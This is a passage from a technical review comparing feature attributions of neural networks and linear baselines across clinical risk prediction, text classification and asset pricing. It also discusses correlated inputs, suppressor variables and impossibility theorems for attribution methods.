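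Two models can also have similar lists of important inputs and very different accuracy. AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs*, used the early medical visits of 11,071 children to predict which of them would have asthma at school age. One of their networks, an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, had an AUC of 0.831, against 0.702 for logistic regression. They report that their networks' importance scores still largely agreed with those from the regression's coefficients.

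AlSaad and colleagues computed their scores with contextual decomposition, which splits the output of each part of the network into a share due to a chosen visit, or group of visits, and a share due to everything else. They checked the method by adding a visit with an invented code to the records. This visit always received the highest score when every child who developed asthma had it and no other child did, and never when it was equally common in both groups. Other comparisons could usefully copy this check, although finding one decisive code is much easier than dividing credit among thousands of weak ones.

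If the agreement is real, the network's extra accuracy must come from something that a list of important codes does not show. The LSTM receives the order of visits, though not their dates, and can respond to combinations and repeats. Repeats may matter here, since the children who developed asthma averaged 10.2 visits and the others 8.6. A better regression might also have closed part of the gap, since accuracy was not the aim of the study and AlSaad and colleagues did little tuning.

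### Models with unequal inputs

In the breast cancer case that Rajkomar and colleagues describe, the network highlighted notes in a woman's record of 175,639 entries. The logistic model never received those notes, so the two models could not have agreed on them. This limits what the case can show about whether the models rely on the same inputs.

The network's developers gave it laboratory results as well as notes, but the study cannot show why the highlights included notes, antibiotics and a nurse's assessment of pressure ulcer risk instead of, for example, the patient's albumin level. For the illustration, Rajkomar and colleagues trained a separate network on each type of data, because the same fact often appears in several places, such as a drug order and a note that mentions the drug. A network trained only on notes can highlight only notes, so the highlights do not show how a network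 with the whole record would have weighed notes against blood tests.

The network's additional input data probably also explains some of its lead in accuracy. For predictions of death in hospital made a day after admission, its AUC was 0.95 and 0.93 at two hospitals, against 0.85 and 0.86 for the logistic model. Kodialam and colleagues cite a supplementary table from the same study as earlier evidence that deep models do not clearly outperform a well-tuned linear model on health records. A regression on the full record would have been a fairer comparison for both accuracy and the highlights.

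A more recent study, *BiPETE* by Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025), gave its models more similar information. The models predicted alcohol and substance use disorders in 65,643 people with depression. The neural network, a transformer, had an AUC of 0.965, and logistic regression on yes-or-no features had an AUC of 0.835. The researchers calculated integrated gradients only for the transformer, so the study doesn't show whether the two models rely on the same codes.

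The accuracy figures suggest that much of the network's lead over the regression came from the time between visits. A version that received the order of visits, but not the number of days between them, had an AUC of 0.883. Adding the days raised it to 0.965, a gain equal to more than half of the lead. The attributions could not have shown this directly, because Lee and colleagues kept each patient's visit times in the reference input. Timing therefore gets no credit of its own and affects the attributions only through the codes. If they had also computed attributions for the regression, the two models' totals for each code might have matched even though the network gained most from timing.

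Their results also cast doubt on the regression as a standard of comparison, because its score may understate what linear models can learn from these records. In a second group, 9,310 people with post-traumatic stress disorder, the transformer had an AUC of 0.965, the regression 0.840, and a naive Bayes model 0.936. Naive Bayes assumes that codes occur independently among people with the same outcome. With yes-or-no features, its logit is a weighted sum, so it is also a linear model, yet it scored almost 0.10 higher than the regression with the same kind of input. However, the naive Bayes result varied a lot between test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.054, and in the depression group naive Bayes did worse than the regression.

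The way Lee and colleagues summarized attributions would cause a further problem in a comparison. They divided each code's average attribution among correctly identified cases by its average among correctly identified controls, and treated a ratio above 1 as a sign of higher risk. If a code averages −0.2 among cases and −0.1 among controls, the ratio is 2, which suggests higher risk even though the code lowers the prediction in both groups.

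### A network trained to imitate its linear baseline

Kodialam and colleagues took a different approach with their network, which they call SARD. They first trained it to imitate the windowed linear model, and only then trained it on what happened to the patients. They call this reverse distillation, because ordinary distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complex one. If $p_g$ is the linear model's predicted probability for a patient and $p_f$ is the network's, the imitation stage minimises

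$$-p_g \log p_f - (1-p_g)\log(1-p_f)$$

up to a weighting for rare outcomes. For any given $p_g$, this is smallest when the two probabilities are equal. In the second stage, true outcomes replace the linear model's predictions as the main target, but the loss can keep a small penalty for departing from those predictions. The researchers chose the strength of that penalty on separate patients.

They compared the models on three outcomes over a six-month period. The table gives their AUCs, including those for a version of SARD without self-attention.

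| Model | Death | Surgery | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed linear model | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.731 |
| SARD without imitation | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.727 |
| SARD with imitation | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.743 |
| SARD with imitation, no self-attention | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.741 |

For hospital admission, the network without imitation scored slightly below the linear model. Imitating the linear model raised the network's AUC above both of those scores. Imitation should have added little if the network had already learned the same relationships. Despite their similar scores, the network had probably missed something the linear model captured, and captured something the linear model lacked.

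Results for groups of patients support the same conclusion. Kodialam and colleagues looked at 189 disease categories and set the alarm threshold in each so that the models caught half of the admissions. Imitation increased the proportion of correct alarms in 147 categories, and in almost all of those, the linear model also did better than the network that had not imitated it. However, imitation might help for a reason unrelated to any particular input, because a predicted probability is a less noisy target than a yes-or-no outcome and may make a large network easier to train.

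#### How close the imitation was

After the imitation stage, the two models' logits for death had a Spearman correlation of 0.897 on patients held out from training. Kodialam and colleagues conclude that the network generalises in the same way as the linear model. If the logits were normally distributed, a correlation this high would still mean that the models ranked about one pair of patients in seven in opposite orders. The correlation also describes the network before it had learned from any outcomes, so it does not show how similar the finished network was to the linear model.

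They matched each unit in the network's last hidden layer to the linear feature with which it correlated most strongly, considering only features with nonzero weights. They then counted the linear features that had at least one matching unit.

| Outcome | Linear features | Matched without imitation | Matched after imitation | Matched after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 106 | 41 (39%) | 71 (67%) | 71 (67%) |
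| Surgery | 2,000 | 52 (3%) | 86 (4%) | 69 (3%) |
| Hospital admission | 1,009 | 43 (4%) | 161 (16%) | 144 (14%) |

Each unit can match only one feature, so the number of units limits how many features can be matched. The percentages therefore may not mean that the network learned most of the linear model's features for death and almost none for surgery. The size of the layer is unclear. Kodialam and colleagues specify ten filters, each of which should produce one unit, but ten units could not match 161 features. If the layer was the same size for all three outcomes, it had at least 161 units.

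If the network had 200 units, it could match at most 10% of the features for surgery, however much it had learned. Matching 200 units to features at random would cover about 85% of the features for death. The difference between outcomes could therefore come entirely from the number of features in each linear model.

Comparing networks on the same outcome avoids this problem, and in those comparisons imitation raised the count every time. But the matches can be weak. After full training, the unit that best matched hearing loss had a correlation of only 0.40 with hearing loss and 0.32 with dementia. The matches are also better evidence of what the network represents than of what it relies on, because a unit may correlate with a feature and have little effect on the output.

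The correlations of individual units nevertheless suggest how imitation may have changed the network. In the network that had not imitated the linear model, the unit most correlated with coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) correlated slightly more with routine hospital care (0.42) than with the disease (0.40). After imitation, the corresponding unit had a correlation of 0.56 with the disease, and its next strongest correlations included other heart conditions. Without imitation, the network may have learned a general signal of how much care a patient was receiving, whereas the linear model had identified a diagnosis.

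#### Where the network's advantage came from

Kodialam and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that gives better evidence about inputs. When they limited SARD to the codes that the linear model had selected in any window, it no longer outperformed the linear model, so its advantage seems to depend on codes to which the linear model gave no weight. They mention this result only briefly, and it may not mean that the network uses different medical facts, because the penalty on the linear model's weights tends to keep one of several correlated codes and drop the others. Some of the dropped codes may describe the same illnesses as the codes that were kept.

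The researchers' explanation emphasises context. For the woman aged 90 or over whose risk the two models estimated so differently, the most influential visit was in 2016, to treat a leg ulcer. The largest attention weights linked this visit to heart disease and heart surgery in 2011. The researchers suggest that the earlier events made the later ones more alarming.

The last row of the table of AUCs suggests that such links matter less in general. Without self-attention, the vector for each visit no longer depends on the patient's other visits. Yet the network kept 0.019 of its 0.022 lead over the linear model for death, and 0.010 of its 0.012 lead for hospital admission. The lead fell substantially only for surgery, from 0.039 to 0.024. So most of the advantage for death and admission must have other sources, perhaps the extra codes, finer timing, or combinations of codes within a single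 visit.

Kodialam and colleagues also found that patients for whom the network did better had more visits than those for whom the linear model did better. They think this suggests that the network benefits from a longer clinical history. It could equally reflect repeated codes, which the linear model's yes-or-no features don't capture.

### Important words in text classification

Text makes it easier to give both models the same information, since each can receive the same words. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared models on three tasks: deciding whether a Yelp review is positive, whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and whether a hotel review is fake. Their linear model was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes using a weighted sum of word features. The others were XGBoost, an LSTM with attention, and BERT, a transformer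 pretrained on a large amount of general text.

The SVM and the LSTM are the most relevant pair because their accuracy was similar. The SVM correctly classified 92.3% of Yelp reviews and the LSTM 93.9%, compared with 80.8% and 82.6% of film sentences and 86.3% and 88.4% of hotel reviews. BERT was more accurate than both, especially on film sentences, where it classified 92.2% correctly.

For each text, Lai and colleagues listed the $k$ most important words in each model and measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists together. If the lists share $m$ words, this is

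$$\frac{m}{2k - m}$$

Two lists of ten that share five words have a similarity of 0.33, not 0.5. The researchers obtained the lists in three ways, using LIME, SHAP, and each model's built-in measure. The built-in measures were coefficients for the SVM, improvement in fit for XGBoost, and attention weights for the networks.

Their paper prints the top ten words for one restaurant review. Counting the shared words gives the following overlaps.

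| Pair of models | Shared words, built-in measures | Shared words, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 | 5 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 3 |

Two lists of ten words drawn at random from this review would share about two words. By the built-in measures, BERT and the SVM share fewer than that, while the LSTM and the SVM share half of their words.

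The averages over all the test texts follow a similar pattern to the single review. Whichever method Lai and colleagues used, the SVM and XGBoost shared more important words with each other than either did with the networks. LIME and SHAP, especially LIME, tended to make different models look more alike than the built-in measures did. Lai and colleagues explain that LIME depends only on a model's outputs, not on how the model computes them. This supports the earlier warning about comparing attention weights with coefficients, since some of the apparent disagreement disappears when the same attribution method is used for both models.

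Even when models were compared using the same method, the words identified as important depended on which method was chosen. The three methods agreed with one another less for the LSTM than for the SVM or XGBoost, and LIME and SHAP agreed especially little. In the restaurant review, the LSTM's attention weights and LIME scores share five words, no more than the LSTM's and SVM's built-in lists share. BERT's two lists share only one. A low overlap between a network and a linear model can therefore result from the method as easily as from the models.

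Lai and colleagues expected models to agree at least on the few most important words, but found no consistent sign of this. On sentences from film reviews, the built-in importance measures for XGBoost and the LSTM agreed on the top one or two words less often than they would have by chance.

They also expected more overlap when two models gave a text the same label. There generally was for film sentences, but for hotel reviews the overlap was no higher, and sometimes lower, than when the labels differed. Restricting a comparison to cases with matching labels, as Thackshanaramana B did, therefore does not ensure that the models rely on similar inputs.

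Longer texts usually had less overlap. Chance alone would produce part of this effect, because two random lists of five words share 1.25 words on average when drawn from a sentence of 20 different words, but only 0.25 when drawn from a text of 100. For the same reason, the top codes for patients with long records will tend to overlap less, even if the two models differ no more for them than for other patients.

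The important words also varied more from text to text in the LSTM than in the SVM. This is partly due to how importance was measured. An attention weight depends on the surrounding words, whereas an SVM coefficient is the same in every text, so two words that appear together always have the same order of importance in the SVM.

The comparison has two further limitations. The SVM produces labels rather than probabilities, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME the values 0.999 and 0.001 instead. LIME's explanations of the SVM therefore could not reflect how close a text was to the decision boundary, as they could for the networks. Lai and colleagues also did not compare retrained copies of each network, whose attributions may differ enough from one another to explain some of the gap between the networks and the SVM.

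### Predictors of stock returns

In finance, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) made a much larger comparison, applying one importance measure to every type of model. The models forecast the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks between 1957 and 2016, using 94 characteristics of each stock, such as its recent returns, size and trading volume. They also received each characteristic multiplied by each of eight economy-wide variables, and indicators for the company's industry.

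The best network predicted 0.40% of the variation in monthly returns on data it had not been trained on. A linear model with a penalty on its weights predicted 0.11%, and linear models that first compress the inputs into a few components predicted 0.26% to 0.27%. These figures are small because monthly returns are mostly unpredictable, but differences of this size can still be valuable to an investor.

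Gu, Kelly and Xiu measured a characteristic's importance by setting it to zero for all stocks, leaving the trained model unchanged, and recording how much the model's accuracy fell. All the models agreed on the dominant signals, which were recent price trends, how easily a stock trades, and how volatile it is. The measure captures a characteristic's contribution to accuracy on the training data rather than how much of each prediction it explains. But because the study used the same measure for all models, their agreement is more convincing than the agreement between clinical lists.

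They then asked why the networks and tree-based models did better than the linear models if all of them used the same signals. Another of their models, which allowed each characteristic a curved effect but no interactions between characteristics, predicted 0.19% of the variation. This was no better than the stronger linear models, so they traced the gain to interactions. For example, stocks that rose last month tend to do worse this month, and the network's estimate of this effect differed in shape between small and large companies.

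This is reasoning by elimination, and the models also differ in other ways, such as how they limit overfitting. Still, the comparison is a realistic version of the toy example with heart failure and kidney disease, in which two models rely on the same inputs but compute different functions of them.

### Where the fields agree and clash

The clinical and financial studies suggest that a few strong predictors will rank highly in either type of model, as NT-proBNP, age, stroke severity and recent price trends did. But in the text study, the models often disagreed even about the most important word.

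The findings probably differ partly because some studies averaged over many cases, which tends to raise agreement. Gu, Kelly and Xiu measured importance over all stocks together, and Zihni and colleagues over all patients, whereas Lai and colleagues compared lists of important features for each text separately. Words in a text can also replace each other more easily than many other kinds of input. A positive review may contain "fresh", "quick" and "favorite", and a model can label it correctly from any of them, while few other measurements can replace a patient's age.

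Results also differ on whether tree-based models are more like linear models or networks. For text, XGBoost was clearly closer to the SVM than to the networks. In Thackshanaramana B's experiment on tabular data, the linear models were about as close to the networks as to the trees. The form of the input may explain this difference better than the type of model does. In the text study, the SVM and XGBoost treated each text as an unordered collection of words, while the networks read the words in sequence. In the tabular experiment, every model received the same columns.

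That difference in input matters most when explaining a network's extra accuracy. Gu, Kelly and Xiu could attribute it to interactions because their linear models and networks had the same list of inputs, and because they had tested curved effects separately. Comparisons on health records rarely allow this, because converting a record into yes-or-no features for the linear model also discards repeated events and most of the timing. In Lee and colleagues' study, timing appears to account for more than half of the network's extra accuracy. In Kodialam and colleagues' study, removing the links between visits hardly reduced the network's advantage for two of the three outcomes. Adding counts and narrower time windows to the linear baseline would show how much of the extra accuracy interactions could still explain.

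## Why attributions can differ or match for the wrong reasons

A network's risk predictions can match a linear baseline's for nearly every patient even when the two models have very different attributions. Two models that respond to the record in different ways can also have the same attribution profile. The first problem arises easily in health records because the same fact tends to appear in several places.

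### Correlated codes

Suppose nearly every patient with a diagnosis code for end-stage kidney disease also has a procedure code for dialysis. One linear model has weights of (1, 0) for the two codes, and another has weights of (0.5, 0.5). Both models add 1 to the logit for a patient with both codes and nothing for a patient with neither. With an empty record as reference, the attributions for a patient with both codes are 1 and 0 in the first model and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. If 200 of 1,000 patients have both codes and four have only one, the predictions are identical for 996 patients and differ by half a logit for the other four, so the AUCs will hardly differ.

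The type of penalty often decides between these two solutions. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so it favours an even split. An L1 penalty, on their absolute values, is 1 for both, so it favours neither. Training then usually puts all the weight on whichever code happens to predict slightly better in that sample. Penalties that drive most weights to zero, like the one in Kodialam and colleagues' linear model, are usually L1 penalties.

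How a network uses its inputs depends partly on its initial weights. In the simplest case, a weighted sum trained by small gradient steps without a penalty, the weights on two identical inputs receive identical updates, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights start at 0.1 and −0.1 and their sum has to reach 1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. Caraker and colleagues state that in real networks, too, the split between correlated features depends on the initial weights.

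They also say, too strongly, that the ratio between the two attributions is infinite for L1-penalised regression whenever the features have any positive correlation. If two codes have a correlation of 0.5 and each has its own effect on the outcome, an L1 penalty will normally keep both. Keeping one feature and dropping the other is a problem for near-duplicates.

Their main theorem is that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two features are interchangeable in the data, some good models will rank the first higher and others the second. A stable and complete ranking has to choose one order, so it is unfaithful to the models with the other order. Averaging attributions over many retrained models avoids the contradiction by treating the two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues surveyed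 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

The interval for excess disagreement described earlier doesn't protect against this. Suppose the L1 baseline gives the two codes (1, 0) on half of the bootstrap samples and (0, 1) on the other half, while the networks average (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance between the profiles is 0.5 every time, so the interval will clearly exclude zero. Averaging the baseline's profile over many bootstrap samples before the subtraction would remove the gap. But if doctors record one code a little more reliably than the other, the baseline will select that code nearly every time, and averaging won't remove the gap.

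Correlation also makes attributions a poor guide to which input matters in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider an outcome of the form

$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \text{noise}$$

and use Shapley values to divide up the accuracy with which the features predict $Y$. Take ten features, each with a variance of 1. If they are independent, $X_1$ gets a value of 1 when it alone drives the outcome ($\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$) and 0 when only the other nine do ($\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 1$). If all ten are identical copies, the order reverses, and $X_1$ gets 0.1 in the first case and 8.1 in the second. (The paper gives $\gamma^2 d^2$ for the last case, which would be 100, but the ten equal values have to add up to the explained variance, which is 81.) Verdinelli and Wasserman describe measures that remove the effect of correlation, but warn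 that they introduce other biases, especially when some combinations of features are rare.

### When grouping duplicates helps

If both kidney codes belong to the same group, the group's total is 1 in either model and the difference disappears. This works only if the analyst adds the contributions with their signs. Weights of 2 and −1 would also give the same predictions for patients with both codes, and a model with a weak penalty can end up with weights like these. The group's signed total would still be 1, but the sum of the absolute values would be 3.

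Grouping attributions by time period can mislead even when the totals are signed. Suppose a patient has a diabetes diagnosis from four years ago and a metformin prescription from last month, and the two nearly always occur together in the data. An L1 baseline might give the prescription a weight of 1 and the diagnosis 0, while a network gives each 0.5. All of the baseline's attribution then falls in the last year, while half of the network's falls in older history. The old diagnosis adds nothing to what the recent prescription already shows, so this difference doesn't mean that the network is using extra information from the older records.

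This risk is common in chronic illness because the same codes recur year after year. For a patient with long-standing heart failure, "heart failure in the last year" and "heart failure before last year" are nearly duplicates, and a model can put the weight on either.

One quick check is to refit the linear baseline with an L2 penalty. If its predictions hardly change but its total attribution to older history rises to the network's level, the choice of penalty caused the original gap. The analyst can also look at patients who have only one of the two codes, such as those with a new diagnosis. The two models make different predictions for these patients, so the models' accuracy can show which is right if there are enough of them. A third option is to merge the inputs for each chronic diagnosis into a single "ever recorded" input before training either model, but the analyst can then no longer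 tell which period matters for those codes.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor is an input that has no statistical relationship with the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two sensors. The first records a brain signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

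$$x_1 = s + d \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear model has weights (1, −1), since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In the paper's second example, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.04, but the best linear combination gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$ and has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome.

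Their third example applies directly to comparisons of time periods. A model that distinguishes brain activity after a stimulus from ordinary activity may use the difference between the intervals before and after the stimulus. It will then give large weights to both intervals, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the earlier one already contained information about the stimulus.

The medical equivalent is a laboratory value whose usual level differs from person to person. Suppose that creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, predicts admission only through its change since last year. A patient's level, measured from the reference, was 3 last year and is 4 now. A model with weights of 1 for the recent level and −1 for the older level attributes +4 to the recent period and −3 to the older one. A second model receives the change as a feature and attributes +1 to it. The two models compute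 the same function of the two measurements, but the older period has an absolute total of 3 in the first model.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, offer age as another medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to adjust the reading. They give a formula for the simplest case, in which $x_1$ carries the signal, $x_2$ does not, and the noise in the two has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The ratio of the best weights is

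$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor again gets as much weight as the informative input.

Changing the attribution method doesn't solve the problem. In a linear model, integrated gradients and Shapley values are both proportional to the weight, so a suppressor with a large weight gets a large attribution. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many methods in this two-input case and finds that most of them credit the suppressor. Permutation importance also credits it. With the numbers above, the paper's formulas give an increase in error of about 0.5 for the suppressor and 1.9 for the informative input. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor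 variables* (2021), tested popular methods on simulated data and also found that many performed poorly when suppressors were present.

It is debatable whether these attributions are wrong. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think that suppressors cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature, because a model can have a large weight on an input and still produce outputs that are statistically independent of it. But if reliance means that the output changes when the input changes, the creatinine model does rely on last year's value, and its attributions correctly show this. It would be wrong to conclude from them that last year's value predicts admission by itself. For the developer, older history is still worth storing, because the model cannot compute the change without it.

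For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's score:

$$p_j \propto \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, F(x)\big)$$

In the example of two sensors, this covariance is zero for the suppressor. The covariance also solves the problem of duplicates, because it depends only on the data and the model's predictions. Two models with the same predictions for every patient get the same covariances, whether their weights are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). However, an input the model does not use gets credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. Covariances therefore describe the information in the predictions, and cannot show whether changing an input would change the predictions.

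Their theorem covers only linear models, although one can calculate the same covariance for a network's logit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea by fitting a linear approximation around each case and transforming its weights in a similar way. This reduced the credit given to suppressors on a benchmark of non-linear tasks.

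### Matching profiles from different functions

The toy models of heart failure and kidney disease illustrate the opposite error. Without their constants, they are $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$. The two models have the same attributions as each other for a patient with both codes, but different outputs for a patient with only one.

Averaging over a whole population does not necessarily expose the difference. Suppose 10% of patients have both diseases, 15% have only heart failure, 15% only kidney disease, and 60% neither. The table gives the average attributions, along with those of a third model in which having both diseases has a larger effect.

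| Model | Average for each code | Share of each code | Logit added by one code | Logit added by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.25 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| $2x_1x_2$ | 0.10 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| $5x_1x_2$ | 0.25 | 50% | 0 | 5 |

The shares are equal in all three models because the population and the functions are symmetric. Raw totals distinguish the second model from the first, but the third has exactly the same average profile as the first.

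Completeness implies that if two models have the same output for the reference record and the same attributions for a patient, they must also have the same output for that patient. A match can therefore hide a difference in function only if averaging across patients cancels the difference or if it occurs on records outside the comparison. Comparing the models patient by patient removes only the first possibility.

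A zero attribution can also mislead. Consider a model that outputs 1 if a patient has exactly one of two codes, and 0 otherwise:

$$h = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

For a patient with both codes, whichever code is added first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1. Each code's Shapley value is therefore zero, and so is its integrated gradient. A model that ignores both codes would have the same attributions for this patient, although removing either code changes $h$ from 0 to 1.

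Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a similar match in trained networks. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their average AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same watermark pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both test sets.

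Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and measured how much importance the watermarked area received compared with the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the version of the photographs used in training explained at most 3%. Watermarks received high attributions even in networks trained without them.

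The measure may account for some of this because it uses absolute values, and signed attributions might have separated the networks better. The watermark's importance also fell when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, as expected from methods that multiply by the distance between the input and a reference of zero.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

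Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail in this way. They ask whether an analyst can tell from a feature's attribution for one patient how the model's output would respond if that feature changed within some range around the patient's value.

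Suppose a model's only input is blood pressure, rescaled so that a patient's value is 1 and the reference is 0. By completeness, the input's attribution is $F(1) - F(0)$. A model that rises steadily with blood pressure, $F(x) = x$, gives an attribution of 1. So does a model that rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.8$, falls back to 1 at $x = 1$, and keeps falling. But a small rise in the patient's blood pressure increases the predicted risk in the first model and reduces it in the second.

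The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take any value in an interval around the patient's value, and the reference has some probability of lying outside the range of changes being considered. Second, for any behaviour within that range and any function made of two linear pieces outside it, the class of models contains a model that matches both. Networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

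Under these assumptions, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the patient, some model in the class has both. It follows that no test based on the attribution can reliably distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as a risk that rises with the feature and one that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of the test's specificity (the chance of correctly accepting the first kind) and sensitivity (the chance of correctly detecting the second), each taken for the worst model in the class:

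$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A positive attribution does not guarantee that increasing the feature increases the prediction, and a zero attribution does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a network does not rely on a forbidden input just because the input's attribution is zero.

Both quantities describe the worst case, so the theorem doesn't show whether attributions are informative about the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted the direction or size of the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better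 on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

This is strong evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict the effect of small changes. It is weaker evidence against using them to compare what two models do with a patient's whole history, because these methods measure the effect of a large change, such as going from an empty record to the actual one.

Despite the theorem, all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. In a comparison with a network, the linear baseline's attributions therefore show how it responds to each feature, whereas the same numbers for the network are compatible with almost any response near the patient. Gradients are still reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, and running the model on altered inputs always works, given enough runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether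 a fairly smooth model responds to ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

Restricting the models to a simple class does not always help. One example is the set of curves $F(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed and $a$ comes from a normal distribution. This class is too simple for the main theorem to apply, but for a range of reference distributions, the attribution at $x = 1$ and the slope still have opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time.

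The theorem does not strictly apply to yes-or-no codes either, because they have no values in between. For a code, the natural question is what happens if it is deleted, and the function $h$ above shows that attributions can fail to answer that too. Coarse groups leave less room for error. If an analyst divides the record into two periods, the Shapley value of the older one is the average of the effect of adding the older history to an empty record and the effect of adding it to the recent history. Reporting both effects alongside the average would reveal a cancellation like the one in $h$.

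### What agreement between accurate models can show

Attributions that agree across different models still have some value. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. Because they had generated the outcomes, they could compute SHAP values for the true function as well as for the trained models. For each dataset, they collected the ten most accurate models, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy.

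They measured how well the models agreed on the ranking of features, and how closely a model's attributions matched the truth. Across datasets, agreement between the models had a correlation of 0.79 with the accuracy of the ranking, but only 0.33 with accuracy on the direction of each feature's effect. How often the models predicted the same label correlated much less with the accuracy of the ranking (0.09) and about equally with accuracy on direction (0.34). Predictions could still be informative, because agreement on labels ignores how confident each model is.

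Agreement between models is linked to accuracy partly by arithmetic. If each model's attributions are the true ones plus independent errors, small errors bring the models close to both the truth and each other. However, models that share an error can agree and still be wrong. In the simulations, the features included every systematic influence on the outcome, but a health record may omit smoking, and all the models may then rely on a code for chronic lung disease instead. They would agree closely on the code's importance, even though it is partly a proxy for smoking.

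SHAP usually ranked the features well, but the average results also hide some bad failures. In the worst datasets, the correlation with the true ranking fell to about 0.5, and in one dataset the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of twenty in another. Wang and colleagues found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good attributions, and that correlation between features was the main property of the data that made attributions worse. Averaging SHAP values over the ten models made the directions more accurate but did not eliminate the failures.

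Different models' attributions tend to become more similar with more training data. Poiret and colleagues trained linear and non-linear models on growing samples from five public datasets and found that the models' SHAP values converged. With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied widely. They did not include neural networks, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to them, but it is still a reason to repeat a comparison on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the training patients. If the gap between the network's attributions and the linear baseline's keeps shrinking, much of it probably comes from limited data. A gap that levels off is more likely to reflect what each type of model can represent, as Thackshanaramana B's theorem predicts when the data contain interactions.

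### Different inputs and different reasoning

When two models are compared on the same patients, output scale and reference, their exact Shapley values depend only on the functions they compute. Different attribution profiles therefore prove that the functions differ. This is a modest conclusion, since models with weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) also compute different functions.

To claim that a network relies more on older history than the linear baseline does, an analyst should show that the gap in attributions is larger than the variation between reruns and that it remains after refitting the baseline with an L2 penalty or merging the duplicates. Comparing attributions cannot establish the stronger claim that older history gives the network information the baseline lacks, because that claim is about accuracy.

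None of these claims is about reasoning, since two models can rely on different inputs and still reason the same way. The models with weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) rely on different codes, but both add up weights. Likewise, one model may use a diabetes diagnosis and another a metformin prescription, and both in effect infer that the patient has diabetes. Attributions are totals for entries in the record, so they differ between these two models even though the medical inference is the same.

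The same attributions can also arise for different reasons. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that identical weights play different roles in different data. In the creatinine example, the weight of −1 on last year's value removes the patient's usual level from this year's reading. If the two inputs were unrelated, the same weight would mean that a high value last year was itself a good sign. The attribution is −3 in both cases, so we can tell which interpretation is right only by knowing how the inputs are related.

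## Testing reliance by removing inputs

Attributions divide up the output of one trained model, so an analyst who wants to know what happens without an input has to remove it. In the earlier example, an old diabetes diagnosis nearly always comes with a recent metformin prescription. A network may use the diagnosis heavily, and its predictions will get worse if the analyst deletes the diagnosis from its inputs. But a new network trained without the diagnosis could do just as well by using the prescription.

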